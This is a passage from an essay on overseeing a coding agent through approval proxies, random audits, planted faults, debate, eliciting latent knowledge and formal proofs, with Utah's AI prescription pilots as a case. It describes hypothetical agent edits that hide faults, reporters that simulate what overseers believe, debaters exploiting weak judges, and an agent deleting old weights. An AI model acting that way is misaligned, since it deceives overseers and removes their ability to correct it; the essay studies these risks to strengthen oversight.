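Planted errors may also make an automatic reviewer look better than it is. An agent corrects the errors it notices before it submits a change, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it missed. A reviewer built on a similar model is likely to miss many of them too, even if it catches most planted errors. A proxy trained on the engineer's decisions could catch more of the agent's errors if she tends to notice what the model overlooks and still reviews enough of the faulty changes for the proxy to learn from her rejections.

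## How could anyone tell that the prediction no longer matches the person?

Once the gate approves 900 of the month's 1,000 changes, the engineer has to review some of those 900 herself to compare its decisions with her own. In an *audit*, a human judges a random sample of the cases that the gate decided without her. Because the sample is random, she can use it to estimate how often she would disagree with the gate across all 900.

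### Why chance has to pick the cases

Suppose nine of the 900 changes copy medical records into temporary files. The engineer would now reject them, but the proxy still scores them at 0.97. To save her time, the developers ask her to check the 18 lowest-scoring approved changes, which are just above the cut-off of 0.95. She could agree with all 18 every month and never see an edit that copies medical records.

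The proxy's confidence comes from the same weights as its mistakes. Checking uncertain cases helps adjust the cut-off and improve the proxy where it is weak, but it won't find cases where the proxy is confident and wrong. If the 18 are picked at random instead, each of the nine edits has a 2% chance of being picked, whatever its score. The agent must not be able to predict the draw, as with the coin in Christiano's counterfactual loop.

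The developers should also hide the gate's decision until the engineer has made her own. Some disagreement is still normal, because people are inconsistent. The developers can measure her inconsistency by showing her changes she decided on months ago. If she contradicts her earlier answers 4% of the time, a proxy that disagrees with her in 4% of audits may be matching her about as well as any predictor could.

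Audits reveal widespread drift quickly. In the earlier example of a gate after a year of use, the engineer would have rejected 90 of the 900 changes it passed. Eighteen random audits a month would find about two of these in the first month, and the chance of finding none in two months is about 2%.

Rarer errors take far longer to find. If 1% of the 900 changes are bad, an auditor who checks 18 a month and misses nothing will find a bad one every five to six months on average. By then about 50 bad changes will have gone through. If she catches only 13.6% of the bad changes she audits, like Anthropic's testers, she will take about 41 months on average to find one, and roughly 370 will have gone through. The chance of finding nothing in a whole year is 11% if she misses nothing and 75% if she catches 13.6%.

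The 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for someone who audits about one change per working day, since the testers faced a long stream of prompts. But the developers can't interpret a year in which she catches nothing unless they have some idea of her catch rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose the share of bad changes is p, and n audits find none. A perfect auditor would get this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

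p = 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n audits find no bad changes, the rate of bad changes, p, is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate the audits would turn up a bad change more than 95% of the time. If the auditor catches only a fraction s of bad changes, each audit finds one with probability p·s, so the bound on p becomes about 3/(n·s).

| Audits with no errors found | Auditor misses nothing | Catches 45% | Catches 13.6% |
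|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 216 (a year at 18 a month) | 1.4% | 3.1% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.74% |
| 22,000 | 0.014% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Showing that fewer than one change in 1,000 is bad therefore takes 3,000 clean audits by a perfect auditor, or about 22,000 by one with the testers' catch rate. At 18 audits a month, the first would take 14 years and the second 102. If the perfect auditor finds one bad change in n audits, the upper bound on the rate of bad changes rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

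The bound also applies only to the proxy and the mix of changes that the auditor sampled. If the developers replace the proxy every few months, they can't simply add up 14 years of audits, because each replacement makes the older audits weaker evidence. An agent that edits its own code also keeps altering the kinds of change that reach the gate.

### Utah's staged handover

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that hands decisions from physicians to an AI system in stages. Nolla Health's app asks adults with acne about their health, scans their faces, and prescribes a topical treatment from a short approved list. As with an approval proxy, the state has to judge when people can check less, although the app follows treatment rules rather than a record of one physician's decisions.

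According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. In the second, the app prescribes on its own and physicians review its decisions weekly. In the third, they audit at least 10% each month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) adds the company's limits of 100 patients for the first stage and 500 for the second. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews followed by weekly samples.

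If the physicians found no errors among the first 100 patients, the rule of three would bound the error rate at 3%. No errors among 500 would lower the bound to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians catch every error. If they caught only half, the bounds would double to 6% and 1.2%.

The state requires the app to agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases before it can advance. An app with five disagreements in 100 cases would just meet this standard, but its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. Both percentages count a harmless disagreement over which cream to use the same as a dangerous prescription. Physicians may also be more inclined to agree with the app if they see its recommendation first.

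The state also requires that the app miss no *hard stops*, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, under which it must not prescribe. This requirement covers some of the dangerous cases, but the relevant sample is only the patients who should have triggered a stop. If 2% of 500 applicants are pregnant, pregnancy tests the app about ten times, and catching all ten rules out only miss rates above about 26%.

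Utah appears to have dealt with a similar problem in an older pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot's agreement originally let the whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group with 25 of the 250 prescriptions could have advanced with a perfect record despite a true error rate of up to 11%.

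The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter standards for a third company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medications. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state moves to monthly random samples. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would meet the second standard, but the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%.

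These thresholds haven't led the state to move quickly. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for suspending the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) because a physician still reviewed every renewal. The pilot was still in that first phase in November, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

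The later stages are more controversial. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholarship that warns of human review becoming occasional instead of continuous. Under a draft state law from November, "meaningful review" would require a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time to judge would not count. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the current pilots.

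I think the draft is right to separate these. An audit can estimate how often the app makes mistakes, but it doesn't protect the 90% of patients whose prescriptions no physician checks. A hurried physician who approves every prescription in advance may not protect them either, which is presumably why the draft excludes that too.

Suppose the third stage reaches 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one in 10,000 causes serious harm. Serious harm would then occur about once every ten months, and a 10% sample would include a case about once every eight years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months. The state therefore also requires physicians to review every reported adverse event, and a serious one returns the app to full human review. Relying on reports could work well for a painful rash, but not for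 harm that a patient doesn't connect with the treatment.

### Planting faults to test the auditor

The adjusted rule of three requires the auditor's catch rate, and airports have a well-established way to measure such a rate. *Threat image projection* inserts prerecorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into images of real luggage, records whether the security officer notices the threat, and gives the officer feedback. Real bombs are so rare that an officer could otherwise work for years without learning whether they would spot one. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales cite Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens.

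The coding agent's developers could add two faulty changes a month to the engineer's 18 audits. Suppose she catches 12 of the 24 planted in a year. The best estimate of her catch rate is 50%, but with so few tests it could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. If her 216 real audits found nothing, the upper bound on the share of bad changes would be 2.8% with a 50% catch rate and 4.8% with a 29% catch rate. A more precise estimate would require more planted faults, which would take someone time to write and the engineer time to review.

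*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until the sample is large enough, and using a large set of images that represent what officers need to find. It also recommends accounting for difficulty, since a knife is harder to see from some angles or in a crowded bag. Faults planted in software also vary in difficulty. If most of them are obvious, the measured catch rate will overstate how often the engineer catches subtle ones.

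Some planted images also look artificial, which could make them easier to recognise as tests. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) studied this with security officers and images from an international airport. The engineer could recognise a planted code change by its style, or by looking for it in the codebase and not finding it. The developers can't merge the change to prevent this, so they may need a copy of the codebase for audits. They also have to keep her decisions on planted changes out of the proxy's training data, unless they want the proxy to learn from them.

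People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so planting faults probably makes the engineer more attentive. That improves the audits, but her catch rate in them is likely to be higher than in ordinary reviewing without planted faults.

The developers can also send planted faults to the gate, without waiting for the agent to make those mistakes. If the gate passes 20 of 100 harmful edits, they have found in an afternoon a problem that random audits might take years to reveal. But they can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. The test would omit the medical-records edits if nobody had realised that the engineer's standards had changed.

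### More time or more auditors

Spending more time on each audit should raise the auditor's catch rate, but it also reduces how many changes she can check. Suppose she has three hours a month. She could do 18 audits of ten minutes with a catch rate of 13.6%, or 1.5 audits of two hours with a catch rate of, say, 80%. If 1% of changes are bad, she would find one about every 41 months with the quick audits and about every 83 months with the slow ones. She finds more with the quick audits because they cover 12 times as many changes.

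The comparison reverses for faults that nobody can find in ten minutes. The edit that reruns failed tests looks reasonable until someone studies the logs, so quick audits may never catch such edits, however many audits are done. A single average catch rate hides this. The adjusted rule of three assumes that the auditor is equally likely to notice every bad change, and it gives no bound for a kind she always misses. A mixture of many quick audits and a few slow ones would cover both kinds of fault. Changes that an auditor could not judge even with unlimited time are a separate problem.

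Spending more time on each change is also different from working in longer sessions. CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport officers with a high workload began to miss more items after ten minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU limits screening sessions to 20 minutes, although little is known about how performance changes during them. Code review is a different task, but the engineer would be wise to audit one change a day rather than all 18 on the last afternoon of the month.

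A second auditor helps if the two auditors notice different things. Two auditors who each independently catch 13.6% of bad changes together catch 25% of the bad changes they both read. If they read different changes instead, they find slightly more bad changes for the same effort.

When both auditors read the same changes, the overlap between their findings also helps estimate how many faults they missed. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first auditor found six of the second one's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20, four of which neither auditor found. However, if the auditors share blind spots, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. They also need to find enough faults to compare, which would take years at 18 audits a month.

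### Sampling by possible harm

The developers can also audit the most dangerous changes more often. Suppose 50 of the 900 changes affect permissions, backups or logging. The engineer can still audit 18 changes in total, but choose 14 from those 50 and four from the other 850. Her chance of checking any particular dangerous change then rises from 2% to 28%, while for the rest it falls to about 0.5%.

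Every change still has some chance of being selected, so the developers can estimate the overall error rate by giving more weight to faults from the less-sampled group. But the estimate becomes very unstable, because a single fault among the four ordinary changes would count as about 212 faults, while one among the 14 would count as fewer than four. The method also depends on sorting the changes correctly. The edit that reruns failed tests would be put in the ordinary group because it doesn't mention backups or data, and the engineer would be less likely to audit it than before.

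Even with these methods, random audits are inadequate for disasters. If one change in 100,000 would destroy the company's data, the gate will pass one about every nine years. Ruling out a higher rate would require 300,000 clean audits, which would take 28 years even if the engineer checked all 900 changes every month. As with Christiano's coin, an audit would also come too late to prevent the damage, so the engineer has to decide on such changes before they take effect.

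Random audits can still test whether the gate detects such changes. If 1% of the changes in the ordinary group could damage the backups, 300 random audits of that group would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would only have to judge whether a change *could* reach the backups, which is usually easier than judging whether it is sound.

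## What is a predicted approval worth when the reviewer could not have judged the change?

Audits, planted faults and longer reviews help only if the engineer can recognise a bad change when she examines it. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 changes are flawed, she approves every sound change, and the approval proxy predicts all her decisions correctly. The value of its approval then depends on how many of the flaws she can see:

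| Flaws she can see | Flawed changes the proxy rejects | Flawed changes it approves | Share of approved changes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 95.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

The proxy agrees with her on all 1,000 changes in every row. But when she can see none of the flaws, 90% of approved changes are sound, the same share as before review, so the approval adds no information. A more accurate proxy can't help because this one already predicts all her decisions correctly.

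Some changes to AI systems are already close to the bottom row. If the agent proposes new weights for the language model it runs on, the engineer can test the new model, but she can't tell what it will do by reading billions of numbers.

### A system that reports what a person would believe

The agent may have information that the engineer lacks. For example, before it proposed rerunning failed tests, it might have processed months of logs in which a single test caused most of the failures. Its developers could train it to answer questions such as "Does this edit hide a fault?" instead of predicting whether the engineer will approve. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answers might not be honest.

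Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Sometimes the video looks good only because a thief has taken the diamond and put a fake picture in front of the camera. To predict that video, the model has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so it contains information that the video leaves out.

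The developers add a *reporter*, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do well in that training. A *direct translator* puts the model's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the developers can't use the training data to tell them apart. They differ when people are misled by what the camera shows, which is when an honest answer matters most.

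Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If people mislabel 2% of the cases, a perfect direct translator matches 98% of the labels and a perfect human simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator.

An approval proxy is a human simulator by design. It is working correctly when it predicts that the engineer will approve the edit that reruns failed tests. People go wrong when they treat that prediction as information about the edit.

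### Remedies, and a proof that none can be certain

Christiano and colleagues tested each possible remedy by looking for any plausible case where it would fail. In one remedy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer then gives the wrong answer, and training corrects the reporter.

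But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. The reporter would fail only when the tampering relied on something no human understands.

Other remedies depend on how the reporter works. Developers could penalise complex reporters, since a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's model of the world grows, so the simulator may eventually be simpler. Developers could also compare answers across similar cases. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one leaves visible traces, a reporter that mentions only the visible theft is probably a human simulator. However, a dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent.

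The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal from a contest the centre held. The proposal would reward reporters for giving different answers when the diamond is safe and when a thief has faked exactly the same video. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases because it relies on what a person could see.

The 2021 test is deliberately strict, so a remedy that fails it might still work on real systems. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one large class of remedies can't offer a guarantee. Its example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they also want to ask about sunshine, which nobody measured. The system could give its own best estimate, or the answer the developers would judge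 true.

Their theorem shows that no training method relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because a system that simulates the evaluation can do equally well in training. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a system, and it doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found signals in those activations of whether a statement is true, even when the model's text was misleading. Methods that use activations can also fail, as one did on the convincing but wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

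### Predicting what she would say after two days

The developers could instead train the proxy to predict the engineer's considered approval, as Christiano suggested for his approval-directed agents. Suppose she now finds 60 of the 100 flaws but would find 85 if she spent two days on each change. A perfect predictor of her considered approval would reject 85 changes. If she would miss all 100 flaws however long she thought, the predictor would still approve every change.

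The developers would also need examples of considered decisions. Each would take the engineer 16 working hours, so she could produce ten a month if she did nothing else, and on average only one of the ten would concern a flawed change.

Harris and colleagues tested a method that does not need examples of the best judgements. They labelled each training example with a description of the judge who evaluated it, and later asked the model to respond as if a better judge than any in the training data were evaluating it. The developers could label each of the engineer's decisions with the time spent on review, such as "two minutes" or "three hours", and then ask the model for the verdict of a reviewer with unlimited time.

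In one experiment, a small language model had to mark a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. The reward imitated a judge who likes agreement. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for endorsing it, with *s* varying between 0.5 and 1.5. The model was also given a label indicating how suggestible the judge was. Without that information, it would have gained nothing on average from honesty if *s* averaged 1, as its range suggests. After training, Harris and colleagues set the label to 0%, a level that had not appeared in training.

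| Labels during training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The nine training runs with correct labels had two different outcomes, which the averages don't show. In six, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

A second experiment trained models on political writing with four different slants, then asked for writing that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator. The original model's responses were even-handed 82.0% of the time. After the biased training, the figure was 49.8% without labels and 64.8% with correct labels, so the labels offset a little under half of the drop. Another AI model graded the responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

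These experiments suggest that a model can sometimes behave as a better judge would want, without examples from that judge. But the researchers knew exactly how their judge was biased and could describe the bias in the label. Developers can label how long the engineer spent on a decision, but not a blind spot that nobody has discovered. The addition task was also easier than the problem it represents, because some of the judges in training already rewarded honesty more than agreement.

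### Giving her other AI systems to help

The engineer might see more flaws if other AI systems helped her look. *Amplification* breaks a hard question into smaller ones until a person can check each piece, with AI systems doing most of the work. For the edit that reruns failed tests, the smaller questions might be which tests failed last month, how often each failed, and whether the failures of the test that failed most often had anything in common. She could check each answer against the logs in a few minutes, and together the answers would probably reveal the fault.

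In a *debate*, AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them. The AI arguing against the edit could point the reviewer to the test that causes most of the failures, without having to explain the whole test system.

If this kind of help let her see 90 flaws instead of 60, a perfect proxy for her assisted decisions would reject 90. The help could even work where she sees no flaws on her own, if steps she can check lead to them.

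*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes the mixed experimental results on debate. In early tests, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts. In later tests where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Judges also did better when researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

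When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped in that setting only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The engineer is somewhere between these situations, because she has access to the same logs as the agent but no time to read them.

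The 2026 paper's experiment gave each participant only one debate, so that earlier debates could not affect their judgement. The paper found that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not. If the same is true of code review, the developers can't get the full benefit of debate on 1,000 changes a month by replacing the engineer with a cheap AI judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges, though for a narrower task. A weak model was better at rewarding or penalising a stronger model's answer when it heard a critic's argument. The paper also cites 2025 research that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. When Wells and colleagues trained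 debaters with a weaker AI judge, accuracy in mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Christiano and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if the assistants were perfectly honest. Training a neural network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that also explains why they fold that way. Even if the assistants could help people understand a great deal, the agent might still rely on patterns that nobody could explain to the engineer without unreasonable effort.

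### Learning from the changes she can judge

The developers could also train the proxy only on changes the engineer can judge confidently, and hope that it applies the same standards to harder ones. In related research on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong model learns from the judgements of a weaker one. Harris and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which the strong models avoided some of their weaker teachers' mistakes but not all. They avoided more after extra training on unlabelled material related to the task. This suggests that a model can avoid its teacher's mistakes when it already has a clear concept of what the teacher is trying to judge.

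Which of the engineer's mistakes the proxy corrects probably depends on whether they form a pattern. Suppose she misses 40 of the 100 flaws because she is tired, and her tiredness affects all kinds of flaw equally. She then rejects about 60% of the changes with each kind of flaw and none of the sound ones. A proxy that can recognise those flaws will predict a 40% chance of approval for each flawed change. A gate that requires 95% will therefore block them all, which makes it more accurate than the engineer.

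Now suppose the reviewer catches every obvious fault but always approves edits that hide occasional failures, and that 40 of the flawed changes are edits like this. The proxy will learn that she approves them, because the simplest explanation of her decisions includes this blind spot. No cut-off on its predicted approval scores will then separate these edits from sound changes.

If she sees none of the flaws, the month's record contains no rejections. Her past decisions about simpler changes might still help. If she has rejected short edits that obviously hid a fault, the proxy might recognise the same fault in an edit of 5,000 lines. But her record fits the rule "reject edits that hide a fault" and the rule "reject edits in which the engineer would notice a hidden fault" equally well. This is the vault problem again, and only changes that she can't judge would show which rule the proxy had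 learned.

### Taking her mistaken beliefs into account

An approval might still be useful evidence if the system knew what the engineer believed when she gave it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball. A system that treated those rewards as accurate would learn to put the hand there. If the system knew that people thought they saw a grasp, it could conclude that they wanted one.

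Lang and Forré describe each outcome by its *features*, here meaning the things a person cares about. The true value of an outcome and the score that a person gives it are then

true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much she values it)

her score = sum of (how far she believes it is present × how much she values it)

Suppose the engineer scores two changes. She misjudges one of them and understands the other.

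| Change | What it does | What she believes it does | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun failed tests | Reduces false alarms and hides a fault | Reduces false alarms | +2 |
| Stop recording errors | Hides a fault | Hides a fault | −10 |

If the system knows what she believes, it can infer that fewer false alarms are worth 2 to her and a hidden fault is worth −10. The first change reduces false alarms but has a hidden fault, so its true value to her is 2 − 10 = −8. The system should not propose it, even though she would approve it.

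If she never recognised a hidden fault in any change, her scores would not show how much she minds one. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this point. The ambiguity in her scores disappears if every combination of features that can occur can be built by adding and scaling the combinations she believed were present in the cases she saw.

In principle, this approach could reject all 100 flawed changes even if the engineer sees none of their flaws, as long as she has recognised and scored similar flaws elsewhere. But it needs an accurate account of both what each change does and what she believes. When she can't judge a change, her decisions can't confirm the account of what it does. If developers train a system on her answers to produce that account, they could end up with a human simulator.

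A system that decides a reviewer's "yes" means "she didn't notice" also risks overriding sound decisions, because it may be wrong about her beliefs. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader belief model can be enough if it can represent the true one, and suggest building it from the internal features of large language models. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not yet tested the idea.

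### Letting a machine check a proof

A proof can establish that a change has some property even if no person understands the change. In a *formal proof*, each step follows fixed rules, and a program called a *proof checker* checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that an AI system can write the proof and its mistakes do little harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, so they don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

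Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any make it crash. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB, rather than only the inputs a fuzz test tries.

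The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and show that each will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The Rocq proof checker confirmed the results, and the project took a few weeks. Smith's title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), gives the proofs' length. At one line a second for 160 hours a month, the engineer would need about 26 years to read them all.

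Suppose 30 of the 100 flaws would make the program crash, and the engineer can see none of them. A gate that required proof that the program never crashes would stop all 30, and the share of approved changes that are sound would rise from 90% to 92.8%. The other 70 flawed changes could still get through. The gate might also hold up sound changes because the agent couldn't find a proof. In Anthropic's project, there were targets that Claude could not prove.

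Each proof also depends on a simplified description of the computer. In Anthropic's project, programs ran a single sequence of instructions on one type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of the Linux operating system. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would also never crash, but it would be useless.

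### Someone still has to choose what to prove

The edit that reruns failed tests shows how an agent can correctly prove the wrong claim. The agent could prove that the new test system reports a failure only if all three runs fail. A machine can check this claim, but it only describes how the edit hides the fault. The engineer needs a proof that no two processes ever write to the same file at the same moment. The agent couldn't prove this, because it is false. The failed attempt might well expose the fault, but only if someone thinks to ask for the proof.

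Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a similar gap in *The proof is in the spec*. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic recently had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software tools into a formal language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the software is correct, because a checked proof covers only the formal model and the *specification*, the precise statement of what the software should do. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck.

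In mathematics, the statement is often much easier to check than the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long and contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The theorem itself fits in a sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Software rarely has such a short and settled statement of what it should do. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "verified".

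The assumptions behind a proof need checking too. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a published proof about a system called SP1. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets an author declare an *axiom*, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The review therefore lists what the code assumes as well as what it proves. The proof's publishers had acknowledged assuming, among other things, that the system's memory was consistent and that some of its lookup tables were correct. If one of these assumptions were false, the checker would still accept the proof, but the real system might not behave as the theorem describes.

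One practical response is to separate theorem statements from their proofs so that people can concentrate on the statements. In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) describes a template that stores the statements in their own folder and automatically checks each proof against them. A related registry lets human experts sign off on the statements. The engineer could then review a page of specifications instead of thousands of lines of code.

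She would have to write those specifications herself or examine them closely. If the agent writes them and the approval proxy predicts that she will accept them, a specification that leaves out the important property could pass, just as a flawed edit could. The checker would then confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

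## What is left of review when nobody can verify the work?

When the coding agent proposes new weights for its language model, tests and machine-checked proofs can only partly show whether the change is good, and nobody can establish that it is. The company still requires the engineer's approval. Whether that makes sense depends on what the approval is for, because a single approval serves several purposes.

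### The jobs that one approval does

| Job | When nobody can check the change | Can the approval proxy do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the change is correct | Mostly lost, apart from what tests and proofs cover | Only as well as she could |
| Authorising the change | Survives | Only if someone with the authority has delegated it |
| Keeping a person informed | Survives in part | No |
| Making someone answerable | Survives formally, but may be unfair | No |
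| Keeping the power to stop | Survives if harm becomes visible and people can undo the change | It can trigger a stop, but people must be able to stop the proxy too |

Authorising a change means deciding whether it may take effect, which depends on more than its quality. Even without knowing whether the new weights are any good, the engineer can refuse to install them in the week of a major release or decide that hospital customers should get them last.

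A reviewer who has to approve a model's new weights also learns that the model changed. If customers complain in June, she knows about the change in May and can start looking there. If a proxy approves the weights for her without telling her, the only record of the change may be in a log that nobody reads.

A company can require a person who approves a change to explain it or repair the damage, and it can fire her. It can't do any of this to a proxy. But holding the engineer responsible for 1,000 changes a month that she could not judge only gives the company someone to blame, without making the changes any safer.

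Of the reviewer's powers, the power to stop the agent depends least on understanding its work. Suppose a new model's bad weights cost the company 100 a day, and the harm becomes visible after five days. If the reviewer can then restore the old weights immediately, the company loses 500. If the agent has deleted the old weights, or has spent the five days rewriting other software with the new model, stopping it may no longer undo much. So the company has to keep a copy of the old weights, and a way to restore them, where the agent cannot change either.

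### Predicted consent and given consent

Suppose the proxy correctly predicts, with 99% confidence, that the engineer would approve the new weights. She still hasn't approved them. Consent is something a person does, and it changes what other people may do. If a man correctly predicts that his neighbour would lend him her car and drives off in it without asking, he has taken it without permission. A more accurate prediction would not change that, because he would only know more about her.

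Asking the reviewer, unlike predicting her answer, also lets her refuse for a reason nobody expected, attach a condition, or ask a question that changes the proposal.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggests a demanding form of given consent. AI systems should ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee, and the person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks. The AI might need to teach her the background first, and perhaps quiz her. Schulman calls the idea deeply flawed. It would slow everything down, so there would be strong pressure to drop it, and regulators might use it to protect jobs that AI could do. It would also be hard to apply to the new weights, since nobody could pass a quiz on what they will do.

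The best reply to the argument from consent is that people already accept substitutes for consent. Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what the patient would probably have wanted. The engineer could also consent once to the whole arrangement by telling the developers to let the proxy approve routine edits as she would. Asking her about each one would then waste her time, and a proxy that predicted what she would approve after careful thought might serve her better than the approvals she gives when tired.

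The comparison with the unconscious patient is weak, because doctors presume consent only when they can't ask, and the engineer is available to be asked. Delegation is a much better answer, and it probably works for routine code. But the permission then covers only what she actually agreed to. If she agreed in January that the proxy could approve routine edits, she did not agree that it could approve new model weights in June. The proxy also can't extend its own powers by predicting that she would agree, because then one real "yes" would be enough to authorise everything afterwards.

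The engineer also approves changes on the company's behalf, and the company could give that task to a colleague or to software. So the objection is weaker for code than it would be if the system were spending her savings or sharing her medical records. The main question for the company is whether somebody with the authority chose to hand the decision to the proxy, or whether small changes to the gate's settings gradually moved it there.

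### Keeping the right to decide while losing the decision

Economists have studied how a person can keep the right to decide without having much influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior with formal authority chooses among several projects, and a subordinate recommends one. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, but each can make an effort to find out. The superior's expected payoff is

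EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here E is the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. The superior's best project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. The last term, g(E), is the effort it takes her to become informed.

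An informed superior picks her own best project. An uninformed one could also choose a project herself, but some would do serious harm and she can't tell which. Doing nothing is worth 0, and accepting the subordinate's recommendation is worth αB, which is more than 0, so she accepts it. She could overrule the subordinate at any time, but without information she has no reason to, so the subordinate has real authority.

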